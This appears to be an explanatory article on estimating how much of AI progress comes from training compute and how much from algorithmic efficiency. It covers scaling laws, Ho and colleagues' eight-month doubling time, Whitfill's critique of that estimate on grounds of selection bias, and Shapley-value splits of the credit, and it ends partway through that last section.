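# Estimates that split AI progress into compute and algorithms

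## What it means to split AI progress into compute and algorithms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve because developers train them with more computation and because better algorithms and data get more out of each unit of computation. Researchers have tried to measure the two contributions separately. The best-known estimate for language models, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

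Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that if the compute needed for a given capability falls quickly, laboratories with far smaller budgets can soon match what a leading laboratory has just achieved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs to progress: compute, algorithmic advances and data. Most estimates combine the last two into one quantity, software progress, which covers every gain that does not come from more training compute. Many writers call this quantity "algorithmic progress" even when better data accounts for part of it.

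### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ FLOP in 2020 and GPT-4 about 2×10²⁵. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶. These counts normally cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it, and the difference can be large. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop it when experiments are included.

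The comparison also needs a measure of performance. A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average, over a test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5%. Some papers report perplexity, which is the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of e², or about 7.4.

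Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and found that each doubling of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) multiplied the loss by about 0.95, provided that data and training time were not the limit. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs. In words, the loss is a floor that no model can get under, plus a penalty for having too small a model, plus a penalty for having trained it on too little text. In symbols:

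L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor on the loss, which reflects the unpredictability of the text itself. Hoffmann and colleagues found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Such formulas are called scaling laws, and this one remains standard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it with nearly the same constants.

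The same two quantities give an estimate of training compute, C ≈ 6ND. To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this estimate with a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found that the two differed by at most 10%.

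Two DeepMind models illustrate the formula. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, their training took about 5.0×10²³ and 5.9×10²³ FLOP, nearly the same, but the formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. That gap is large compared with the effect of adding compute. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, spread evenly over a larger model and more text, would only lower the loss from 1.94 to 1.86, because the penalties shrink slowly and the floor does not move.

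Chinchilla did better because its developers divided the compute budget differently between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed that advice partly to experiments that used one fixed training schedule for every model, which made short runs look worse than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues instead advised increasing model size and training data in equal proportion.

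### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. An innovation's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to achieve the same improvement without it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, relative to some reference algorithm or year.

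If a new algorithm reaches any given loss with a third of the compute, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces the model that the old algorithm would have produced with 3×10²⁴ FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is 3, and the run's effective compute, measured relative to the old algorithm, is 3×10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer also buys four times as much hardware time for the next run, the two factors multiply, and effective compute reaches 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP.

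The same arithmetic gives an estimate of the gain from Gopher to Chinchilla. If DeepMind had kept Gopher's ratio of data to model size and enlarged both until the formula gave Chinchilla's loss, the run would have needed about 2.1×10²⁴ FLOP, some 3.6 times what Chinchilla used. Ho and colleagues separately calculated that the new advice reduced the compute needed for the largest models of their time by a factor of 2 to 4, depending on model size. This gain required neither a new kind of network nor a faster chip, so the literature counts a better way of dividing compute between model size and data as algorithmic progress.

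A single factor is a simplification because it assumes that a new algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a very large one, which is not true of some innovations. The definition also fixes a goal that developers often don't share. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that Hoffmann and colleagues' proportions are best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may train a smaller model for longer because it will be cheaper to run.

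Papers report the speed of progress either as a yearly factor or as a doubling time. If efficiency doubles every eight months, it doubles 1.5 times in a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.83. A yearly factor of g corresponds to a doubling time of 12 × log 2 / log g months. Yearly factors of 4, 5 and 10 therefore correspond to doubling times of 6, 5.2 and 3.6 months.

### A direct measurement: image classifiers, 2012 to 2019

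The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to pick an old achievement and measure how much compute newer methods need to match it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose AlexNet, the image classifier that set off a surge of interest in neural networks in 2012. Their version of AlexNet reached 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Top-5 accuracy is how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses.

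Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, took public re-implementations of later classifiers and trained them on the same images, mostly with the suggested settings. For each one they multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images and by the number of passes through the collection that the model needed to match AlexNet. The models that held the record for a time were these:

| Model | Year | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
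|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed about 2.6 times as many operations per pass as AlexNet but learned in an eleventh of the passes. ShuffleNet's savings came more from using fewer operations per pass. By 2019 the total savings had reached a factor of 44, which Hernandez and Brown translate into a doubling of algorithmic efficiency about every 16 months. Over the same years, Moore's law, the historical doubling of computer hardware performance every two years, would have given a factor of 11.

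The 44-fold saving depends partly on choices about how the models were trained. AlexNet came within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its creators had stopped there, the total saving would have been 30-fold. The training schedule mattered even more. With the standard schedule, many of the newer models reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the 31st pass, when the size of the training adjustments dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every model except AlexNet, which often raised the measured saving by a factor of 2 to 4 with no meaningful change in final accuracy.

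Splitting progress this way also doesn't show how much each algorithmic idea contributed. Hernandez and Brown ran only a few ablations, experiments that remove one component to measure its effect. They could not get ShuffleNet to learn at all without batch normalization, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network in a stable range. When a system cannot work without a component, there is no obvious way to assign that component a separate share of the total.

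The rates varied for other tasks. Matching ResNet-50, a more accurate classifier from 2015, took 10 times less compute after four years, so efficiency doubled about every 17 months, close to the AlexNet figure. In machine translation, the 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 system to reach the same quality, a doubling about every six months. A handful of tasks cannot establish a general rate, and Hernandez and Brown list this first among the limitations of their work.

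They also argued that 44 may be a serious underestimate, because the measurement starts with AlexNet. It captures the fall in compute needed to match an earlier model's performance, which researchers now call catch-up progress. It leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved over the methods of 2011, which might have needed an enormous amount to reach the same accuracy. They suggested that such first-time gains could be worth a factor of 100 or more, but did not measure them.

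The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 25-fold by 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, with good reason, since it applies a saving measured on a small image classifier to the largest systems of 2018.

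### How fast training compute has grown

Estimates of algorithmic progress need to be compared with the growth of physical compute. Ho and colleagues used a 2022 estimate by Sevilla and colleagues that compute doubles about every six months, or grows four times a year. In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated that analysis with three times as much data and found that compute for notable models released since 2010 had grown 4.1 times a year, with a 90% interval from 3.7 to 4.6. Compute for models among the ten largest at their release grew faster at first, then slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, and that developers had to build dedicated clusters once they had used up this slack.

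The compute used to train language models started from a low base and grew about 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024. For the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about fivefold a year once they had caught up with the rest of the field in 2020. Epoch AI summarized all these trends as four- to fivefold growth a year and tested this by projecting forward from GPT-3. Fourfold growth would have put the largest model at 1×10²⁵ FLOP when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and fivefold growth would have put it at 3×10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2×10²⁵, which lies between the two.

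The newest figure is at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, for a total rise of roughly 10,000-fold. In another summary, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year. The growth came from more chips, longer training runs and better chips. Longer runs supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but they may stop adding to it, because Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which waiting longer stops making economic sense.

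Doubling compute every six months and efficiency every eight months multiplies effective compute by 4 × 2.83, or about 11, each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) arrives at a similar figure, about 10 times a year, by multiplying the gains from better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms.

### The algorithmic part as a residual

Hernandez and Brown could count operations because AlexNet is small by modern standards and anyone can train a model that matches it. Most people care more about how much compute a 2014 method would have needed to match a 2023 language model. Researchers can't count operations in that case, because no one would pay for the training run and it might not work. They use a scaling law to estimate the compute instead, which usually makes the algorithmic part a residual, meaning the improvement that added compute can't account for.

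The idea is older than language models. Hernandez and Brown describe a 2013 study by Katja Grace that applied it to chess and Go. Grace took published estimates of how much playing strength improves when hardware speed doubles, calculated how much improvement Moore's law would have produced, and attributed the rest to software. Economists measure productivity growth the same way, by taking the growth of an economy's output and subtracting the part that growth in labour and capital accounts for.

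A residual includes errors as well as the quantity it is meant to measure. Suppose a new model performs as well as an older method would have with 10²⁵ FLOP, and outsiders estimate that its developer used 10²⁴. The algorithmic gain appears to be a factor of 10. If the developer really used 2×10²⁴, the gain was only a factor of 5, and the error in the compute estimate doubled the apparent gain. Such errors are a practical concern because companies often do not disclose their training compute. The residual also includes gains from better training data. Ho and colleagues state that their method cannot distinguish these from gains due to better use of the same data.

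Research using these methods addresses two questions. The first is how much of AI progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms, which depends on how well other factors can be removed from the residual. The second is what changes when someone finds an algorithmic idea earlier than it would otherwise have been found. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, an idea that triples it equals nearly thirteen months of ordinary progress, and every run that uses it starts with three times the effective compute. If other researchers would have found the same idea a year later anyway, capability may return to its earlier path after that year. It could also stay higher, for instance if the better models help researchers find the next idea sooner. A measured rate of efficiency gain does not settle which of these happens, because it shows how fast ideas arrived, not what would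 have happened if one had arrived sooner.

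## How the eight-month doubling time was estimated

The eight-month figure covers pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. It excludes what developers do afterwards, such as fine-tuning the model for particular tasks or prompting it to reason in steps. Ho and colleagues collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023, fitted a scaling law that includes each model's date, and used the fit to calculate how fast the compute needed for a given performance had fallen. Two of them, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, had used this method on image classifiers in 2022 and found a halving time of nine months.

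### The data

Ho and colleagues looked for papers that reported perplexity on any of three test texts: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection. Researchers had used these tests for years, so both old and new models have scores on them. The search covered about 200 papers, and the team evaluated another 25 models itself, for a total of more than 400 models. About 231 of them had the four facts the analysis needs: perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size. Of these, 103 were transformers, and most of the rest were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary.

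Most of the models are small by current standards. Among those whose training compute is known, about 80% used between 4×10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, while GPT-3 used about 3×10²³. Ho and colleagues left out models that look up documents while answering, models compressed after training and models trained to imitate a larger one, because they expected these to follow different scaling laws. They also kept at most three models from any one paper, because models from the same paper tend to share methods and counting all of them would make the result look more certain than it is.

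The perplexity scores are not perfectly comparable, because papers differ in how they split text into tokens and how they clean it before testing. Switching one recurrent network from whole words to pieces of words, with no other change, lowered perplexity by about 30%. In another case, undoing the formatting quirks of WikiText-103 lowered it by about 10%. Training on Wikipedia also helps with a test made of Wikipedia articles. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter reimplementation of GPT-3 cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59.

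Ho and colleagues estimate that one year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, and they argue that changes in testing habits cannot have shifted perplexity by that much every year. This argument is reasonable against steady drift but weaker against one-time changes, since a single change in testing that lowered perplexity by 30% would equal about three years of measured progress.

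### Adding time to the scaling law

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues gives the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, but it describes one fixed algorithm. Ho and colleagues let N and D count for more as time passes. They replaced them with an effective model size and an effective amount of data:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

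Y is the model's publication date in years, Y₀ is a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of the two kinds of efficiency. If g_D were 0.7, a given dataset would be worth about twice as much to a model published one year later, because e^0.7 is about 2. Substituting the effective amounts into the scaling law gives the formula that they fitted:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

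Fitting the formula gives α_year and β_year, the rates at which the two penalties shrink each year. Dividing each rate by its exponent gives the yearly growth in model size (g_N = α_year/α) or data (g_D = β_year/β) that would have had the same effect. The formula omits the floor E, which Ho and colleagues could not estimate well from their data. A and B have separate values for each of the three test texts, and the other four numbers are the same for all three.

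The estimate relies heavily on the assumptions that efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate and that it depends only on the date, so any two models published on the same day are treated as having equally good algorithms.

### Turning the fit into a doubling time

Effective data has doubled after a time T_D when e^(g_D × T_D) equals 2. Taking logarithms gives the doubling time, and the same steps work for model size:

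T_D = ln 2 / g_D = (β/β_year) × ln 2

T_N = ln 2 / g_N = (α/α_year) × ln 2

Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is proportional to N_eff × D_eff. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, which makes the growth rate of effective compute g_N + g_D. Each growth rate is ln 2 divided by a doubling time, so the doubling time of effective compute is:

T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

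Suppose the efficiency of model size doubles every 24 months and the efficiency of data every 12 months. Over 24 months, effective model size doubles once and effective data doubles twice, so effective compute doubles three times. That is one doubling every eight months, which matches the formula.

In their preprint, Ho and colleagues estimate α at 0.068, α_year at 0.004, β at 0.040 and β_year at 0.036. These values imply a T_N of nearly 12 years and a T_D of about 9.2 months, which combine to a T_C of about 8.7 months. The reported figure, 8.4 months, differs slightly because they refitted the formula to 100 random resamples of the data (bootstrapping) and took the median. The middle 95% of the results ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

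A modest yearly improvement becomes a large compute saving because the exponents are very small. With β at 0.040, doubling the training data lowers the data penalty by only 2.7%. One year of progress lowers the same penalty by 3.5%, which is equivalent to about 1.3 doublings of data, or 2.5 times as much text.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that almost all the progress came from better use of data and almost none from better use of parameters, even though these estimates imply it at face value. Neither α_year nor β_year differs from zero at the 5% significance level, and resamples that give a high value for one give a low value for the other. The combined rate varies less across resamples than either part because these errors largely cancel.

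### Choosing among 90 versions of the formula

The estimated rate could depend on the formula, so Ho and colleagues compared 15 formulas. Some allowed progress in only one of the two penalties. Others gave each test text its own rate of progress, gave transformers their own exponents, or let the exponents change over time. The team fitted each formula with six strengths of regularization, which discourages large coefficients, for a total of about 90 versions.

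Ho and colleagues ranked the versions of their formula by leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one model from the dataset, fits the formula to the rest, predicts the missing model's loss and repeats this for every model. The best version had an average squared error of 0.0485, but they preferred one with an error of 0.0486 because it has fewer parameters and gives a single rate of progress for all three test texts. The chosen version's predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation in the held-out results.

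The same ranking is evidence that algorithms improved at all. Formulas with no time trend had errors of at least 0.063, about 30% higher than the preferred version's. A formula that allowed progress only through changing exponents did about as badly. But a formula that let only the data penalty improve came within about 0.0002 of the best error, and one that let only the model-size penalty improve was not much worse. Cross-validation therefore cannot establish which of the two penalties improved.

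Ho and colleagues also tried the simplest formula, which replaces N and D with training compute alone. Its error was about 0.72, far worse than any other formula's, and it usually gave implausible doubling times of one to five months. They explain that this formula predicts the same loss for any two models with the same total compute, so a model with one parameter trained on 10²⁴ tokens would perform as well as one with a trillion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Real models were less extreme, but the ratio of parameters to training tokens varied by more than five orders of magnitude across the dataset.

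### The estimate and its range

When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten best versions instead of using only the preferred one, the median doubling time was 7.8 months, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months. When the paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they reported 6.1 months for the preferred formula and 7.5 months for all the versions they pooled. The last column below gives the factor by which efficiency grows in a year at each doubling time.

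| Estimate | Median doubling time | Interval | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Preprint, ten best versions | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months (95%) | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) |
| Conference paper, preferred formula | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months (90%) | 3.9× (2.1× to 12×) |
| Conference paper, pooled versions | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 months (90%) | 3.0× (1.4× to 133×) |

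The abstracts of both versions give a doubling time of approximately 8 months, but with different ranges. The preprint's range of 5 to 14 months comes from the preferred formula alone. In the conference abstract, Ho and colleagues give a 90% range of 2 to 22 months, which comes from pooling many formulas and corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.5 to 64 times. (The main text labels the same pooled interval as 95%, but the appendix agrees with the abstract.) The pooled range in the preprint was already nearly as wide, so most of the apparent loss of precision comes from reporting a different estimate in the abstract. Ho and colleagues write that they are sceptical of the fast ends of these ranges and include them for transparency.

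The preferred estimate fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months largely because the exponent β fell from 0.040 to 0.030. The yearly coefficient β_year hardly changed, from 0.036 to 0.038, and dividing it by a smaller exponent gives faster progress. The estimated saving from Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on model size and data also shrank. It had been between 1.75-fold and fourfold, depending on model size, and became between 1.25-fold and 1.6-fold.

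Other changes to the method mattered less. In the preprint, adding a floor to the formula gave a doubling time of 8.8 months, allowing for differences in vocabulary gave 8.0, and modelling similarity between results from the same paper gave 8.1. The definition of training data mattered more. Ho and colleagues normally counted each token in the dataset once, although some developers train on the same text several times. Counting every token processed, including repeats, gave 3.5 months when they dropped about 90 models with unknown training schedules, and 9.1 months when they assumed those models were trained on their data once.

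Like Hernandez and Brown, they also tried directly comparing the training compute of a reference model with that of later models that had about the same perplexity. The doubling time was 5.9 months with GPT-2 as the reference, 6.9 with Gopher and 14.9 with Megatron-LM, a 2019 model from Nvidia. They did not rely on this method because the estimate depends heavily on the reference model, and few later models had both a similar perplexity and a known training compute.

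An eight-month doubling time is fast compared with most software. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison of programs for linear programming, a standard type of optimisation problem, in which the 2020 programs ran about nine times faster than those from around 2001 on equal hardware, or one doubling every six years. Estimates for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are closer to eight months, with the amount of experience needed halving every 5 to 18 months.

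Extending the language-model trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warn against taking this number literally, because their dataset contains no gain of even 10,000-fold. Such a gain could not be observed directly, since early researchers did not train language models with enormous amounts of compute. The figure also assumes that each innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but when Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested key innovations in small training runs for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they could account for less than a tenfold gain.

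### Changes of pace and the transformer

Ho and colleagues assumed a constant exponential rate and tested that assumption in a limited way. They let the rate change at the start of a chosen year, and tried each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the break when it was set at 2017. The other break years also gave faster progress afterwards, but usually only slightly. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, though their test could have missed a smaller one. Data from before 2017 is sparse, so any estimate of the early rate is unreliable.

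The transformer appeared in 2017, and Ho and colleagues estimated its contribution separately. They multiplied the loss formula by a constant between 0 and 1 only for the transformers in the dataset. The fitted constant lowered the loss by about 4.6%, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 7.0%.

They converted this into a compute-equivalent gain by estimating how much less compute a transformer would need to match the loss of a model without the transformer's advantage. They estimated a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. A 4.6% improvement corresponds to such a large gain because loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the same fit, doubling both model size and data, which quadruples compute, lowers the two penalties by only about 5% and 2%.

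A 7.2-fold gain equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate, or about a fifth of the 22,000-fold total on a logarithmic scale. That figure is for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimated gain for runs of 10²² FLOP was 6.6-fold. The conference paper estimates a 9.6-fold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5.

These estimates may be too low. Transformers handle long passages better than recurrent networks do, and Ho and colleagues did not control for the length of text that each model could use. They roughly calculate that growth in this length could have reduced loss by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. The transformer may also have made it easier to use more compute productively, they say, in which case some of the gains they attribute to scale depended on the transformer. They state that experiments are better suited than their regression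 to measuring any single innovation.

### Why time and compute are hard to separate

Epoch AI notes in its summary of the paper that better algorithms and larger training runs historically arrived together. A regression separates two causes by comparing cases in which one changed and the other did not, so it could not separate them if training data always increased in step with the date.

An artificial example shows how much this matters. Suppose that every model published in a given year used the same amount of training text, and that this amount grew tenfold each year. Suppose also that the data penalty fell by 12% a year. More text and better algorithms would both contribute to that 12%, and all three of the following splits would fit the data exactly:

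| Exponent on data (β) | Yearly coefficient (β_year) | Doubling time of data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.059 | 4.2 months |
| 0.04 | 0.036 | 9.2 months |
| 0.05 | 0.013 | 32 months |

Shifting the exponent by 0.01 changes the doubling time by a factor of two or three, and no amount of such data would be enough to determine which row is right.

In the real dataset, some models were much larger or smaller than was typical for their year, and the estimate depends entirely on these departures from the trend. Comparing small and large models from the same year shows the effect of scale, and comparing models of similar size from different years shows the effect of time. The dataset allows only a few such comparisons for the early years.

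The transformer also complicates the estimate, because it arrived shortly before training compute began to rise sharply in 2018 and 2019. One large innovation could make a time trend look like steady progress. To check this, Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to only the non-transformer models. The central estimate was 8.8 months, close to the main result, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. In the conference paper, the 90% interval is −11.7 to 8.0 months.

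A negative doubling time means that algorithms were getting worse. At −30 months, the compute needed for a given performance would double every 30 months. Removing the transformers left about half the data, and the remaining models were consistent with either progress or decline, so the check does not show whether steady improvement continued apart from the transformer.

### Selection bias

The estimate relies on models that were unusually large or small for their year, so it matters why they were. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that developers choose how much data and compute to use based partly on how good their algorithms are, which they can test in small experiments before a large run. The formula of Ho and colleagues leaves out these differences in quality because it assigns every developer the same algorithms on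 a given date.

Economists call this an omitted-variable problem. Suppose a developer with better algorithms can beat its rivals using a modest amount of data, so it does not collect more. The dataset then contains models that did well with little data, and a regression that ignores algorithm quality will underestimate β, the effect of data. The estimated rate of progress is β_year/β, so it will be too high.

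Whitfill makes the argument precise for a simplified case in which the model is so large that only data limits performance and the loss has no floor. He adds a term ε for the part of a developer's data efficiency that the date does not explain. Taking logarithms of the scaling law gives:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − βε

Ho and colleagues' formula has every term except the last. If ε is unrelated to ln D, leaving it out adds noise but does no systematic harm. If the two are related, the estimates approach the wrong values however large the dataset is. In Whitfill's proof they approach:

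estimated β = β × (1 + s/V)

estimated β_year = β_year − β × g × s/V

Here s is the covariance between ln D and ε, which is positive when developers with better algorithms use more data and negative when they use less. V is the variation in ln D left after removing its trend over time, and g is the yearly growth of ln D. When s is negative, the estimated exponent is too low and the estimated yearly coefficient is too high, and both errors make the estimated rate of progress too high. A positive s reverses both errors, so the estimated rate is too low.

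By Whitfill's theorem, the bias in the estimated rate has the opposite sign to s if datasets grew over time, more data lowers the loss, algorithms improved, and s is greater than −V. The first three conditions are mild. When dataset sizes stay close to their trend, time and scale overlap and V is small, which magnifies the effect of any given amount of selection.

Theory alone does not settle whether the eight-month figure is too slow or too fast. Whitfill suggests that firms with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because both require strong engineering teams, in which case the figure would be too slow. He also argues in the other direction that a leading developer might be able to use less data.

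He ran a simulation to see how large the bias could be, using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. He set the true exponent at 0.37 and the true growth rate of data efficiency at 45% a year, roughly half of what Ho and colleagues found. He then generated artificial losses with different correlations between data and algorithm quality, 1,000 times for each correlation, and estimated the growth rate in the usual way. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5.

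These percentages are growth rates in natural logarithms, so the true rate of 45% means doubling about every 18 months. The two estimates correspond to doubling times of about 50 months and about 9 months, and the second is very close to the 9.2 months that the preprint implies for data efficiency. Whitfill cautions that the exact sizes depend on how much he assumed algorithm quality to vary, so they should not be taken too seriously. The simulation shows that moderate selection could produce the published result from a true rate half as fast, but it is not evidence that this happened.

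Whitfill infers the direction of the bias from the exponent β. Experiments that vary only the amount of data, with the algorithm fixed, cannot have this kind of selection bias. He takes 0.37 as the experimental value of β, from a 2024 re-analysis of Hoffmann and colleagues' results, while Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. If the true exponent is nine times larger, dividing by it gives a rate of progress nine times lower, and the doubling time for data efficiency becomes about seven years instead of nine months. He calls this "very much a first-pass argument" because the two exponents could differ for many reasons other than selection.

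Ho and colleagues had noticed the low exponent and offered a different explanation. They compared their fitted curve with those of Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues, and found that the three have similar slopes between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP and diverge strongly only outside that range. Most of the models Ho and colleagues used fall in a range where it is hard to tell the published exponents apart, so a low fitted value is not surprising.

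The floor in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula supports this explanation. Their exponents apply only to the part of the loss above the floor of 1.69, while Ho and colleagues' exponents apply to the whole loss. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, ten times as much compute lowers the loss from 3.70 to 3.11 starting from a model with 100 million parameters and a billion training tokens, and from 2.15 to 2.01 starting from one with 10 billion parameters and 170 billion tokens. A formula with no floor would need exponents on compute of about 0.08 and 0.03 to match these two drops. Ho and colleagues' fit implies an exponent between these, about 0.05.

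Ho and colleagues gave little weight to the missing floor because adding one to their formula left the exponents almost unchanged. But the fitted floor in that test was zero, so the test did not show what a floor like Hoffmann and colleagues' would do. Leaving out the floor makes both β and β_year look smaller, since both then describe proportional changes in a loss that includes a fixed part. Their ratio, which sets the doubling time, changes much less. Dividing Ho and colleagues' β_year by an experimental β combines numbers measured on different scales, and this alone could produce much of the ninefold gap.

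Whitfill's formulas also make it unlikely that selection accounts for the whole difference. If selection had reduced the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04, it would have raised the estimated β_year by about a third of g. Since the observed β_year is only 0.036, any growth in dataset size above about 12% a year would then imply that algorithms had been getting worse, and datasets grew much faster than that. Selection bias is still a serious problem for the estimate, but a ninefold correction is probably too large.

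Anson Ho, the paper's first author, has accepted the objection. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he wrote that assuming equal software quality across laboratories was "clearly false" and called Whitfill's argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still believes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, partly because several methods support that conclusion. His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, for all training, including post-training.

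Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate based on models that developers chose to build. To avoid this problem, he proposes that researchers either run experiments that assign algorithms or compute at random, or look for an outside event that changed how much compute developers used without changing the quality of their algorithms.

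## Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The eight-month doubling time measures how fast algorithms improved. Their share of the total improvement also depends on how fast training compute grew and on the rule for dividing the gains that compute and algorithms produce together.

### The split on a logarithmic scale

Ho and colleagues extrapolate that algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, and they estimate that training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Multiplied together, these gains raised effective compute about 22-billion-fold.

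Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which is easier to divide. A million is 10⁶ and 22,000 is about 10^4.34, so effective compute rose by 10.34 powers of ten. Compute contributed 6 of these, or 58%, and algorithms contributed the other 42%.

This split depends only on the two growth rates. If compute doubles every six months and efficiency every eight, compute doubles eight times in four years and efficiency six times. Compute's share is 8/14, or 57%, however long the period. Uncertainty about efficiency's doubling time makes the share uncertain too. The preprint's range of 5 to 14 months puts compute's share between 45% and 70%, and the conference paper's range of 2 to 22 months puts it between 25% and 79%.

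Ho and colleagues give further reasons for caution about the 22,000-fold figure. They expect some innovations, such as particular training settings or ways of splitting text into tokens, to stop helping as models grow. Some newer innovations may do little or nothing for small models, and older network designs can be more efficient than the transformer in small runs. They say their work provides no compelling evidence that developers can train extremely small models to match much larger ones by applying every modern innovation.

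The logarithmic split assumes the equation C = A × T, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents as the conventional model. T is training compute, A is the quality of algorithms, and C is an index of capability that is proportional to compute when algorithms are fixed. Under this equation, a better algorithm multiplies capability by the same factor at every scale. The paper rejects the equation because Gundlach and colleagues found that recent algorithmic progress mostly helped large training runs. It offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until compute grows.

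### The Shapley value of two factors

When an algorithm's value depends on how much compute it runs on, the split of credit between them depends on which one changes first. Suppose a developer raises training compute a million-fold and adopts a new algorithm that cuts the compute needed 8-fold in a small run and 350-fold in a large one. These factors roughly match Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for replacing LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with transformers. They measured a 7.9-fold saving in small runs and extrapolated a 352-fold saving at 2023 levels of compute.

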